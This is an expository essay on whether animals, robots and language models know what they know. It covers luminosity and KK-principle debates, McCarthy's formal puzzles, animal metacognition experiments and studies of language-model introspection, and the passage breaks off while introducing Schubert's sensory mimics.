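- Beginning: she feels cold at t₀.
- End: she doesn't feel cold at t₂₁₆₀₀₀₀₀.
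- Luminosity: if she feels cold at a moment, she knows at that moment that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: if she knows at a moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.

These premises contradict each other:

1. She feels cold at t₀, by the beginning premise.
2. She knows at t₀ that she feels cold, by luminosity.
3. She feels cold at t₁, by the margin for error.
4. She knows at t₁ that she feels cold, by luminosity again.
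5. She feels cold at t₂, by the margin for error again.
6. Repeating these steps takes us to noon, when she would still feel cold.
7. Line 6 contradicts the end premise.

Williamson keeps the margin for error and rejects luminosity. Giving the feeling of cold a sharp boundary shows where luminosity fails. In Berker's example, which Srinivasan discusses, feelings of cold are measured in invented units called freezons, with 50 at dawn and −50 at noon. Suppose that the number falls evenly and that the woman feels cold while it is above zero. It reaches zero at 9 a.m. (t₁₀₈₀₀₀₀₀), so she still feels cold at t₁₀₇₉₉₉₉₉ but not a millisecond later. By the margin for error, she doesn't know at t₁₀₇₉₉₉₉₉ that she feels cold, although she is doing everything she can to find out.

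The argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. But the margin premise is that someone who *knows* she feels cold still feels cold a millisecond later, not that anyone who feels cold does. The argument therefore relies on luminosity at every step to get from feeling cold to knowing it.

### Why leave a margin?

Williamson derives the margin from a *safety* condition, that people know something only if they couldn't easily have believed it falsely. In Srinivasan's example, a person looks out of a window and correctly believes that it is raining, but a prankster has put a screen outside that shows a picture of rain. The person doesn't know that it is raining, because they would have believed this even if the rain had just stopped.

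Safety alone doesn't imply the margin premise. As Berker objects, it rules out knowledge only if there is a similar case in which the person believes something false. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold, and so never believe it falsely. Williamson also can't assume that she still believes at each moment whatever she believed the moment before, since she would then believe at noon that she feels cold.

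Srinivasan replies that people are disposed to carry a belief over from one case to a nearly identical one. Someone who judges that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles is disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. Similarly, the woman, who believes that she feels cold, is disposed to go on believing it for another millisecond. Even if she happens to stop believing it as soon as it becomes false, she could easily have continued, so her last true belief is unsafe.

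This reply assumes that a feeling can change while the belief about it stays the same. Many defenders of luminosity deny this. Berker considers the view that once someone has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold, they believe they feel cold only if they really do. On this view, such a person has no false beliefs about feeling cold, even in merely possible cases, so safety gives no reason to doubt the last true belief. He thinks Williamson begs the question by assuming there is no such connection. In *Luminosity Guaranteed*, Barz (2017) also argues that Williamson's argument fails if feeling and belief are connected in this way.

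Williamson's second defence of the margin uses degrees of confidence. The woman's confidence that she feels cold falls gradually. Just after she stops feeling cold, she no longer quite believes that she does, but she is almost as confident of it as before. Since most of that confidence is now misplaced, Williamson thinks her belief a millisecond earlier wasn't reliable enough for knowledge. Berker finds this standard too strict. If her belief begins and ends exactly when the feeling does, he doesn't see how it could be more reliable.

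Srinivasan tests the standard on barns. Mirra sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. She is 70 per cent confident that the first row consists of barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69 per cent confident that the second does. All her beliefs about the rows are true, yet it seems odd to say she knows that the first row consists of barns. Srinivasan admits that one could accept this verdict for barns but not for feelings, if feeling cold is just believing, after reflection, that one feels cold. But beliefs about one's feelings would then not track anything, and knowing one's own feelings would differ in kind from knowing about barns.

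The dispute about feelings thus depends on what a feeling is. The battery is a simpler case. Its charge doesn't depend on what the robot believes about it, so Berker's reply can't restore the guarantee that a robot low on charge knows it is.

However, some conditions inside a computer may be luminous. Srinivasan accepts that a condition could be luminous for a creature whose confidence jumped from nothing to enough for belief exactly where the condition began, but she doubts that human beings work this way. A computer's memory can hold a flag that is either 0 or 1, and its circuits normally read the flag only when it has settled on one value. A program that reads the flag correctly could then know its value every time, with no borderline cases. McCarthy's idea of a program that can read every part of its own state is therefore more plausible for the flag than for the battery, although the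 flag may still not match the battery's actual charge.

Williamson's argument may not apply to mental events either. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, argues that even if no significant mental *state* is luminous, events and processes are among the best candidates for luminosity.

### Knowing that one knows

If we replace "feeling cold" with "knowing that p", luminosity becomes positive introspection, which philosophers often call the KK principle. They now usually use a weaker version, which requires only that someone who knows p be in a position to know that they know it. The earlier model with three possible worlds showed how the principle could fail but gave no reason to think it ever fails for real agents, whereas a margin for error does give one.

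Das and Salow's *Transparency and the KK Principle* presents a simplified version of Williamson's example. Mr Magoo judges the heights of trees by eye. If he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. Suppose he is looking at a tree 100 inches tall.

1. The most he can know is that the tree is at least 95 inches tall. If he believed that it was at least 98, he could easily have believed the same of a 95-inch tree, and been wrong.
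2. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, the most he could have known is that it was at least 93.
3. He could still have believed of the 98-inch tree that it was at least 95 inches tall, and that he knew this. His belief that he knew it would have been false.
4. So when the tree is 100 inches tall, his belief that he knows it to be at least 95 is true but unsafe.
5. He therefore knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall without being in a position to know that he knows.

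He can know that he knows something weaker. He could mistake the tree for one that is 95 inches tall, and the most he could know about a 95-inch tree is that it is at least 90 inches tall. So at best, he can know that he knows the tree is at least 90 inches tall. Each further "knows that he knows" lowers this figure by another 5 inches.

In *Could KK Be OK?*, Greco (2014) replies with a simple model of knowledge in which the KK principle holds. He combines this model with contextualism, the view that what counts as "knowing" varies with the context in which people use the word. In his account, the principle holds within each context but can fail across contexts.

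The battery gauge shows how this might work. Suppose the gauge reads 14, and we take for granted that it is accurate to within 5 points. The charge is then between 9 and 19, so the robot knows that its battery is low. The gauge reads 14 in all of these possible cases, so the robot would know this in each of them, and it therefore knows that it knows. Mr Magoo had no fixed reading of this kind. A technician checking whether the gauge has drifted doesn't take its accuracy for granted, so by the technician's standard the robot doesn't know that its battery is low. The robot may then know this by the household's standard without knowing, by the technician's standard, that it knows.

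Das and Salow defend the principle without changing standards. They begin with how people find out what they know. A traveller packing for a holiday wonders whether to take an address book for sending postcards. She recalls where each friend lives and concludes that she knows all the addresses. She reaches this conclusion by thinking about her friends' houses rather than her own mind. Das and Salow, following the philosopher Alex Byrne, express the method as a rule: if p, believe that you know that p.

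Anyone who applies the rule to something they know gets a true belief, but Mr Magoo could easily have applied it to something he merely believed. Das and Salow answer that he would then have formed the belief in a different way, and that safety should depend only on beliefs formed in the same way. They give the example of a woman who sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped. If it had escaped, someone would have kept her from looking and told her falsely that it was there, and she would have drawn the same inference from a false belief. But as things are, she still knows that the field contains a sheep or a cow. So inferences from things she merely believes shouldn't count against inferences from things she knows.

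An opponent can separate the two cases by how the starting belief arose. The woman's false belief would have come from testimony, not sight, while Mr Magoo would have been using his eyes either way. Das and Salow reject this distinction because they think the way someone formed a belief should help explain why it is true. According to them, the woman's belief is true because she inferred it from something she knew, and it is irrelevant that she knew that thing by sight. This step is debatable, since how well someone can see may decide whether a belief formed by sight is true.

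Even if the defence succeeds, it has limits that matter for a robot. Das and Salow don't apply the principle to agents that lack the concept of knowledge, or to knowledge that an agent can't use in inference, such as that of a person who can produce a friend's telephone number only by dialling it without thinking. A robot that stored Mary's number only as a sequence of finger movements would be in the same position. The defence also doesn't help the robot check itself, because the robot would apply the rule in the same way to a sentence it knows and to a false one.

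The principle remains in dispute. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, accepts that the margin-for-error argument may work against the luminosity of knowledge, but denies that it extends straightforwardly to belief. A robot might then be in a position to know that it believes its battery is low whenever it believes this, yet sometimes know that its battery is low without being in a position to know that it knows. This seems plausible for a robot whose beliefs are sentences in memory, because it can check whether a sentence is there more easily than whether its gauge could have misled it.

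### What a warning light needs

A robot's battery can be low without the robot detecting it. To detect a low battery, the robot needs a gauge and a connection that puts the right sentence into its memory. It can have both without knowing anything about either, so it may not know that it would detect a low battery. To know this, it also needs evidence that the gauge and connection work, and a way to represent its own awareness.

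The robot needs this last kind of knowledge most when a warning fails to appear. Suppose two robots are at 12 per cent charge with their gauges stuck at 80 per cent, and neither is aware that its battery is low. One knows its gauge is unreliable, so it goes to the charger every few hours. The other wrongly believes it would be aware of a low battery, so it sets off with the parcel and stops on the stairs.

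McCarthy's first formula is too strong for most real robots, because it covers every situation, including those in which the gauge has failed. A designer can restrict the conditional to working gauges:

∀s′ ((Works(Gauge, s′) ∧ LowBattery(s′)) → Aware(LowBattery(s′)))

The robot needs a reason to think that the gauge works before it can infer anything from the lack of a warning. A technician can test the gauge by repeatedly draining the battery, measuring the charge with an independent meter, and recording whether the warning appears. But a successful test in March doesn't show that the gauge still works in October. If the gauge could easily have failed since the test, the robot's belief that it would notice a low battery is unsafe, even if it is true. A second sensor can help between tests. For example, the voltage of a nearly empty battery usually drops sharply when a motor starts, so a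 large drop while the gauge reads 80 per cent is a reason to distrust the gauge.

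## Do working systems need a logic of knowledge to know what they know?

In a 1976 draft of his paper on ascribing mental qualities to machines, McCarthy noted that the machines people had found useful so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs. A few programs now have such beliefs, written in an explicit logic of knowledge. Monkeys, rats and language models all pass some tests of whether they can tell what they know, although the animals presumably have no such logic and nobody writes one into a language model.

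### What the wise men need to know

The standard exercise for a logic of knowledge is the puzzle of the king and the three wise men with white spots on their foreheads. In the traditional version, the king asks no questions. He offers his favour to the first man who can tell him the colour of his own spot, and after a while the wisest says that his is white. He reasons as follows:

1. Suppose my spot is black.
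2. The second man then sees one black spot and one white one.
3. He will reason that if his own spot were black too, the third man would see two black spots. The third man would then know from the king's announcement that his own spot was white, and would say so.
4. The third man has said nothing, so the second man would conclude that his own spot is white, and would say so.
5. The second man has said nothing either, so my spot is white.

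The wisest man infers from the others' silence that they don't know the answer, and he uses their ignorance as evidence. But the second man may be silent only because he thinks slowly. To avoid reasoning about how fast people think, *Formalization of Two Puzzles Involving Knowledge* (McCarthy, 1981) uses the version in which the king repeats his question and the men answer in rounds.

McCarthy's axioms are in first-order logic and contain no knowledge operator. Like Moore's, they use an ordinary predicate to express which worlds are compatible with what someone knows, but McCarthy's predicate also specifies the person and the time.

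The king's announcement is hard to state formally. Each man sees two white spots, so each already knows that at least one spot is white. The announcement makes this joint knowledge, meaning that each man knows that the others know it, knows that they know that he knows it, and so on. To express this, McCarthy invents a fourth person, S123, who knows only what the three men know jointly. He can then state the announcement in one axiom: at time 0, at least one spot is white in every world compatible with what S123 knows. Since everyone in the theory has a spot, McCarthy also has to give S123 one, which he calls a penalty for treating S123 as an ordinary individual.

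Another axiom represents the men's initial ignorance. For each colour that a man's spot could have, given what he sees and what the king said, there is a compatible world in which it has that colour. After each round, the men keep only the worlds that fit the answers, and two rounds of noes leave only the world with three white spots.

FOL, a proof checker at Stanford, checked a proof from these axioms that the third man then knows the colour of his spot. This confirmed that the axioms are strong enough for the puzzle, but it didn't produce a machine that could take a wise man's place. McCarthy had hoped to use concepts and propositions as objects here too, but hadn't worked out how to treat learning in that formalism.

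The same paper covers a puzzle in which Mr. S knows the sum of two numbers from 2 to 99 and Mr. P knows their product. Mr. P says that he doesn't know the numbers. Mr. S replies that he knew that, and that he doesn't know them either. Mr. P can then work them out, and once he says so, Mr. S can too. The numbers are 4 and 13. Ma Xiwen of Peking University rewrote McCarthy's axioms to separate the part about knowledge from the arithmetic. A computer search then confirmed the arithmetic. McCarthy suspected that Ma's axioms about learning were too strong and perhaps inconsistent, so he replaced them, though he didn't know whether Ma's proof still worked.

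### The robot that heard itself

In 2005 the philosopher Luciano Floridi proposed a harder variant of the puzzle as a test of self-consciousness. Three robots each receive one pill from a set of five. Three of the pills do nothing, and the other two make a robot mute. A tester asks each robot which pill it received and accepts an answer only with a proof. The robots can't tell the pills apart, so at first none of them can answer. But a robot that hears itself say "I don't know" can work out that its pill was harmless.

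Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues ran this test in 2015 (*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*), first in a simulator and then with three small humanoid Nao robots. A tap on a sensor in each robot's head replaced the pill, and the researchers had muted two of the robots without telling them. When the tester asked the question, each robot tried to prove that it knew it hadn't taken a "dumbing" pill. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. That robot heard itself, added the fact that it had spoken to its knowledge, tried the proof again and announced, "Sorry, I know now!"

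The robots reason in the *Deontic Cognitive Event Calculus*, or DCEC\*, a modal logic with quantifiers and with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, among others. Its designers reject possible worlds and define the meaning of the operators by rules of proof. It also has a special notation for first-person beliefs, the kind that "I" expresses. The robot's proof comes down to this:

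1. A robot that takes a dumbing pill at time t₂ says nothing afterwards.
2. I said "I don't know" at time t₄.
3. Therefore I did not take a dumbing pill at t₂.

In DCEC\*, the robot *knows* each of these lines, and two further axioms let it know what follows from them. If we remove the knowledge operators, three ordinary first-order sentences about a pill and a voice remain, and the third still follows from the other two. The axiom behind line 1 rules out every utterance, so the robot could have reached the same conclusion by saying "good morning" instead of "I don't know". The wise men, by contrast, learn nothing from the answers unless "no" means "I don't know".

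The robots also did not deduce that they were ignorant. They reported "I don't know" because the proof attempt had failed, much as Schubert's retrieval procedure does. So DCEC\* was not used to deduce ignorance, which is the part McCarthy considered hard. It did let the tester ask a precise question about what the robot knows at a given time, although the answer is slightly odd. The question is about t₄, and under the added sentence the robot knows at t₄ what it says at t₄, so strictly the robot proves that it already knew when it said it didn't.

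Before any of this reasoning can happen, a robot must speak, hear the sound, recognise the voice as its own and store the result as a sentence, which is line 2. In the simulator, Bringsjord and colleagues skipped the hearing by showing the utterance as text on a screen and having the program give the robot a ready-made sentence stating that it had spoken. A person then typed the question again, because the new sentence didn't start the prover by itself. The physical robot did hear itself, but the researchers say little about how it told its own voice from an identical one. They mention that the sound could also come from another agent with a very similar voice. If a muted robot mistook its neighbour's voice for its own, line 2 would be false, and the robot would wrongly conclude that it had taken a harmless pill.

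The demonstration doesn't show that the robot is self-conscious, and Bringsjord doesn't think it is. He believes no mere machine can be conscious, though he says some of his co-authors may disagree. He describes the work as engineering a machine to pass a definite test, which requires only the logical structure of self-consciousness. That structure is quite small here, since the researchers supplied every premise except the one about the robot's voice.

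CASSIE, an older language-using agent from the University at Buffalo, combined a term for itself with beliefs about its own beliefs without any modal logic. According to Amir and colleagues, it used a first-order representation and could refer to its beliefs, remember what it had done and report this in the right tense. They contrast it with early versions of Cycorp's KRAKEN, which gathered knowledge by asking people questions but didn't know why they were asking and couldn't recognise that their questions might be annoying. To address this, Cycorp had KRAKEN record each conversation in the same knowledge base as everything else, so that it could reason about what it had asked.

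### Monkeys and rats that decline a test

Animals can't say "I don't know", but they can decline a test. In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) gave two monkeys memory tests on a touch screen. A monkey saw an image, waited, and then had to pick it out of four. After the wait, it could usually decline the test. A correct choice earned a preferred food, a wrong one earned nothing, and declining earned a guaranteed but less preferred food.

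The monkeys could decline the test in two-thirds of the trials and had to take it in the rest. A monkey that declined at random would be equally accurate on chosen and forced tests, but one that declined when it had forgotten the image would do better on the chosen tests, because it would skip many that it would have failed. The monkeys did do better on the tests they chose. *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition* (Crystal, 2019) reproduces one monkey's data, in which this advantage was largest after long delays, when the monkey also declined most often.

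In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal adapted the design for three rats. Each trial had three phases:

- The rat heard a noise lasting between 2 and 8 seconds. Noises of up to 3.62 seconds counted as short, and those of 4.42 seconds or more as long.
- Two openings lit up. Poking its nose into one led to the test, and poking it into the other declined the test. In forced trials, only the first opening was available.
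- In the test, the rat pressed one lever for "short" or another for "long". The right lever earned 6 food pellets and the wrong one none. Declining earned 3.

The rats declined more often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. Their accuracy also fell near the boundary, more so in forced tests than in chosen ones. The declining is slightly puzzling, because a rat that guesses is right half the time and so averages 3 pellets, the same as it gets for declining. But declining does remove the risk of getting none.

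These experiments test for *metacognition*, the monitoring or control of one's own memory, confidence or reasoning. Foote and Crystal first took their results as evidence of it. Crystal changed his mind after J. David Smith and colleagues published a model in 2008 that produces the same pattern without metacognition.

### How to decline without knowing that one doesn't know

In the model, each possible response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. The strength of pressing each lever depends on how long the noise seems to have lasted. The strength of declining is always the same, because declining has brought food in the past.

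A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose noises come in eight lengths, of which 1 to 4 are short and 5 to 8 are long, and the animal chooses whichever option is strongest. The "short" lever has strength 1 when the noise seems to be length 1, and its strength halves with each step up. The "long" lever has strength 1 at length 8, and its strength halves with each step down. Declining always has strength 0.2. When the noise seems to be length 3, the "short" lever has strength 0.25, so the animal presses it. At 4 and 5, the stronger lever has a strength of only 0.125, so the animal declines. Now suppose the animal hears a noise's length correctly half the time, as one step shorter a quarter of the time, and as one step longer a quarter of the time.

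- Length 2 seems to be 1, 2 or 3. The animal never declines and is always right.
- Length 3 seems to be 2, 3 or 4. The animal declines a quarter of these tests. It is always right, even in forced tests.
- Length 4 seems to be 3, 4 or 5. The animal declines three-quarters of these tests and is right in all those it takes. In forced tests it is right only 75 per cent of the time, because it presses the "long" lever whenever the noise seems to be length 5.

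The animal declines more often when the noise is harder to classify, and the advantage of chosen tests also grows, as it did for the rats. Yet the animal only compares three strengths, none of which is about what it knows.

For the monkeys, the model replaces apparent length with a memory trace that decays over time. The monkey declines the test when the trace is weaker than the constant attraction of the guaranteed reward. Crystal reports that this version also fits how Hampton's monkeys behaved after unfamiliar delays and when there had been no image to remember. The model also accounts for the results of experiments in which other researchers delayed the rewards and scrambled their order to make a learned habit less likely. In 2012 Mike Le Pelley obtained the same patterns from basic principles of associative learning. In *Metacognition in Animals* (2009), Crystal and Foote concluded that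 low-level mechanisms were enough to explain the data from all existing methods.

In *Animal Metacognition*, a reply to the sceptics, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argued that associative mechanisms explain some of the field's important results poorly, although Smith had proposed the model himself. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, moved monkeys to new tasks in several tests, and the monkeys continued to decline selectively. They had therefore probably not just learned to decline in response to a particular picture or delay. The result is weaker evidence against Smith's model, because in that model the monkey responds to the strength of its memory, which it can do in any task.

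*Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* (Templer, Brown and Hampton 2018) reports an experiment on a more demanding kind of memory. Monkeys saw five images one after another, then had to choose which of two had come first. When the two images had been close together in the list, the monkeys made more mistakes and were more likely to avoid the test. Since they had seen both images, a missing memory can't explain the avoidance. A defender of the low-level account could still propose that a monkey declines the test when the two memory traces are nearly equally strong.

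An animal that decides whether to take a test while looking at it may be reacting to how hard the test looks. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys*, a 2025 study of six monkeys, measured these decisions both during the delay before the test and when the test appeared. The decisions were accurate at both times. The monkeys could not see the test images during the delay, so they must have relied on something internal.

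Another group measured the confidence of four monkeys by how long they were willing to wait for a reward, since a monkey would presumably wait longer when it was more confident. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports a measure that compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the animal performs the task. The measure is zero if confidence carries no information about accuracy, and it was above zero for every monkey, for both memory and perception.

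Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition appears to rest on introspection of private mental states. Crystal thinks defenders of animal metacognition have spent too much effort finding flaws in particular low-level models, which only have to reproduce the data without metacognition. He asks defenders for an equally explicit model of genuine metacognition, so that researchers can look for an experiment where the two kinds of model predict different results.

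The two sides may be closer on memory than on the length of noises. A rat that declines a test because a noise seems to be of middling length is responding to the noise, whereas a monkey that declines because its memory trace is weak is responding to the state of its own memory. Even if Smith's model is right about the monkey, it describes self-monitoring, in the same sense as a relay that responds to a low battery. It is still unclear whether the monkey also represents the weak trace *as* not remembering.

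### Noticing that something is wrong

Engineers have used similarly simple monitoring on purpose. Anderson and Perlis call their version the *metacognitive loop*. As Amir and colleagues describe it, a system using the loop does three things:

1. It monitors events for anomalies, meaning departures from what it expected.
2. It assesses what kind of anomaly has occurred and what could be done about it.
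3. It guides a response into place, while continuing to monitor in case the response causes problems of its own.

The loop helps with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Such programs tend to recover slowly if the rewards suddenly change. Suppose the household robot collects parcels from two hatches and has learned to value the front hatch at 10 and the back hatch at 1, and then the couriers all switch to the back. The robot always goes to the hatch with the higher estimate, and after each empty trip it moves its estimate for the front hatch one-tenth of the way towards 0. After 21 trips the estimate is still 1.09, so the robot makes 22 wasted trips before it tries the back.

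A robot with the loop could count the trips on which the front hatch falls far short of its estimate. After three such trips, it might discard both estimates and try each hatch again. Amir and colleagues report that even a minimal version of the loop significantly improved the performance of standard learning programs after a sudden change in rewards.

The robot in this example compares some numbers and resets others. It contains no sentence such as "my belief about the front hatch is out of date", though it behaves as we would expect if it had reached this conclusion. Anderson and Perlis also intend the loop for systems that reason about their failures and decide to learn something new. That requires the robot to represent what it has got wrong, since a jammed hatch would produce the same signal of "three bad results".

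### What language models can report about themselves

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its developers don't give it a directory of facts or a predicate for "know". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether such models can still tell what they know. Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

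They used two methods. In one, the model first proposed an answer to a question and then gave the probability that it was true. The larger models were fairly well *calibrated*, which means that answers they rated as 70 per cent likely were right about 70 per cent of the time. In the other method, they trained the model to estimate, before proposing an answer, its chance of getting the question right. They called this P(IK), for "I know". It worked well on questions like those used in training and partly carried over to other kinds, where it was poorly calibrated. P(IK) rose when the researchers put a relevant document in front of the question. P(IK) is the closest equivalent in a language model to the monkey's choice during the delay.

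But P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is. If most people don't know the capital of a small province, a system can predict that it won't know either without examining itself. Felix Binder and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict facts about its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second letter. They also trained a different model to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B was right about itself 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, was right about Llama only 31.8 per cent of the time. The advantage of self-prediction disappeared on more complex tasks, such as predicting features of a long story.

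Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald used a stricter comparison in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. To find which of two sentences a model treated as more acceptable, for example, they compared the probabilities it assigned with the answer it gave when asked. They then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of a very similar model, and found that they did not. The models answered many of the questions correctly, but apparently by using knowledge of English that similar models shared. These findings don't flatly contradict Binder's, because Binder's models had been trained to predict themselves and Song's had not. However, Binder compared models that differed considerably, and different networks may predict each other poorly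 for reasons unrelated to introspection.

Both studies compare a model's reports with its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic changed the model's internal state directly and checked whether its reports changed too. He recorded the network's activity as it processed a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activity for other words to get a pattern that roughly represents the concept. In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it noticed one, and added the pattern to the network's activity.

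At the best injection strength and the best place in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It made no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. That result is good but not conclusive, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would still make none in 100 trials about one time in 20. To check whether injections simply make the model more inclined to answer yes, Lindsey asked it unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, and the injections didn't lead to more yes answers. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, because an injection can make a model talk about the concept without any introspection.

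Outside researchers can inject concepts only into models whose internals they can access, so they have repeated the experiment on open models. Ely Hahami and colleagues also got a success rate of about 20 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Lindsey's. But the success rate collapsed when they changed the task slightly, for example by letting the model choose the concept from a list. In a follow-up, they found that an injection did push this model's answer towards yes, whatever the question was. They then tried a task where a bias towards yes couldn't help, injecting a concept into one of ten sentences and asking the model which one. It was right up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance, though only when the injection came early in the network.

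Two studies from 2026 also had mixed results. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened but often couldn't tell what, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which almost always denied noticing anything. When they added an accurate explanation of how introspection in such a model could work, its detection rate rose from 0.3 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, while false alarms increased by less than one percentage point. So a model may carry a signal about its own state that doesn't show up in its ordinary answers.

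These experiments concern artificial disturbances, and a system that can notice a disturbance may not be able to notice that it lacks a telephone number. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found a mechanism closer to that case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When someone asks this model about a person, a group of internal features promotes declining to answer. If the model recognises the name, other features suppress the first group and it answers. If the name is invented, the first group stays active and the model says that it doesn't know. Much as in Smith's model of the rat, the model declines unless something stronger overrides this response. One predictable failure is that recognising a familiar name may suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact, so it makes up an answer.

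### Where a signal stops being enough

The directory's "not found" code, the monkey's memory trace and the model's recognition of a name are signals that correlate with knowledge without representing it. A system can use such a signal to decide whether to answer, just as it could use the sentence "I do not know Mike's number", and using the signal can be faster. On the evidence so far, a system doesn't need a logic of knowledge to decline a test sensibly, or even to report how confident it is.

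A confidence of 0.1 isn't enough for the robot to explain why it can't ring Mike. The score is the same whether the directory never had an entry for him or the robot has the facts but stopped its search after ten seconds. The robot should ask someone in the first case and search for longer in the second.

Language models can explain their answers, but a fluent explanation may not describe the real cause. Another of Lindsey's experiments shows how to check. He made a model appear to have answered a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into its internal activity before the word appeared, it more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented a reason. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, even when its explanation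 was false.

Planning to remove one's ignorance is harder to reduce to a signal. An engineer can wire a robot to open a directory when its confidence is low as easily as they can wire the relay on a battery. But to plan, the robot also has to work out beforehand that it *would* know the number after looking in one directory but not after looking in another. P(IK) rises when a relevant document is present, but the robot has to predict this rise to choose which document to fetch. Amir and colleagues describe a system that doesn't know whether anyone used radar in a vehicle competition. It concludes that it must find someone who does, and then that a certain researcher may know or may know someone who does. The last step requires beliefs about another person's beliefs about a third person.

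Animals give limited evidence of such planning. Hampton says that monkeys seek information when ignorant. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, a 2023 study, rats had to look behind them to get information for a memory task. They looked back much more often than in a simple reaction task that didn't require it. But in *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, another 2023 study, none of the four rats collected information in advance. Looking back when a cue is missing could be a learned response to its absence, whereas collecting information early would suggest that a rat expected to lack it.

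Games with hidden information require reasoning about what others know. Amir and colleagues suggest Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which each player sees only their own pieces and a referee announces whether an attempted move is legal. Both players hear the announcement, so the opponent also learns from a failed attempt. To stop players from misleading their opponents with moves they know are illegal, the referee answers "Impossible" to such moves instead of announcing an ordinary illegal attempt. The referee therefore also has to keep track of what a player knows. Poker players also consider what their opponents believe about their cards when they bluff.

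A man could pass the wise men's puzzle by counting, although it looks like another such task. If he sees k white spots and nobody has said "white" in the first k rounds, he says "white" in round k + 1. With three white spots, each man sees two and correctly says "white" in round 3. He can follow this rule without reasoning about what anyone knows. We can test whether a system only counts by changing what the men know about each other.

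Suppose the third man's spot is black and the other two are white. The king whispers to each man separately that at least one spot is white, and nobody knows what he has told the others. The first man sees one white spot, on the second man. If the first man's own spot were black, the second man would see two black spots and could answer yes at once, but only if the king had told him that at least one spot is white. The first man doesn't know whether the king did, so he learns nothing when the second man answers no. The second man is in the same position, so both keep answering no. The third man, who counts, sees two white spots and hears two rounds of noes, so in round 3 he wrongly says that his spot is white. To avoid this mistake, he has to take into account that neither of the others knows what anyone else was told.

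## Is registering hunger the same as feeling hungry?

McCarthy's formula Holds(Hungry, s) is true if the agent is hungry in situation s, and an agent can use it to decide to eat before finishing its work. A person who has missed two meals usually also feels something unpleasant, but the formula would be the same for an agent without that feeling.

Philosophers call a mental state *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it, and they call the felt qualities *qualia*. A formula can describe hunger without containing the feeling. The objection is that a system could store the formula, do everything the formula makes possible, and still feel nothing. If bodily self-awareness includes feeling, it may be easy to record hunger in ordinary logic and much harder to build something that is aware of being hungry the way people are.

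### What McCarthy thought robots need

McCarthy knew about this objection and set it aside. In a footnote to his 2004 notes, he mentions philosophers who might think of self-awareness as undifferentiated, like a pure sensation of red. He writes that this is "not at all what is needed for AI", which should study which particular aspects of itself a system can usefully be aware of. In the abstract of his main paper on robot consciousness, he adds that if the advocates of qualia are right, it looks as though robots won't need qualia to behave in any way that humans do.

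That sentence is conditional, and it doesn't rule out robots that feel. Many advocates of qualia think that felt qualities exist in addition to the processes that produce behaviour. If they are right, an engineer who builds those processes gets the behaviour whether or not the robot feels anything.

McCarthy's reply to the philosopher Todd Moody is bolder. Moody had written about *zombies*, imaginary beings that behave like people but have no conscious experience. McCarthy objects that Moody's account is inconsistent, because his zombies behave like humans on one page but are puzzled by human consciousness two pages later. McCarthy argues that a zombie that behaved like a human would talk as though it understood consciousness as well as Moody does. To do this, it would need what Moody might call "pseudo-consciousness", which would share every observable quality of human consciousness, including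 what the zombie reports about itself.

In the same reply, McCarthy insists that human consciousness is useful and not a by-product without effects. By "consciousness" he means a part of memory that many mental processes draw on, which is obviously useful. This is compatible with his conditional remark that robots can do without qualia, because qualia there are whatever a robot might still lack once it had such a memory. The robot may then have everything we have, but if it still lacks something, the lack won't show in its behaviour. An engineer can carry on without knowing which is true, but someone who wants to know whether the robot suffers still has no answer.

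### Bob, Alice and Charlene

Schubert thinks the question has an answer and that we have to look inside the robot to find it. The "Pretty Hard Problem" is to find general criteria for which systems have experiences, whereas the philosopher David Chalmers's "Hard Problem" is to explain why there is experience at all. Schubert, in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, approaches it by imagining three people he calls *sensory mimics*:

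- Bob is deaf. His glasses display speech and other sounds as text, so he can hold a normal conversation and complain about a noisy motorbike.
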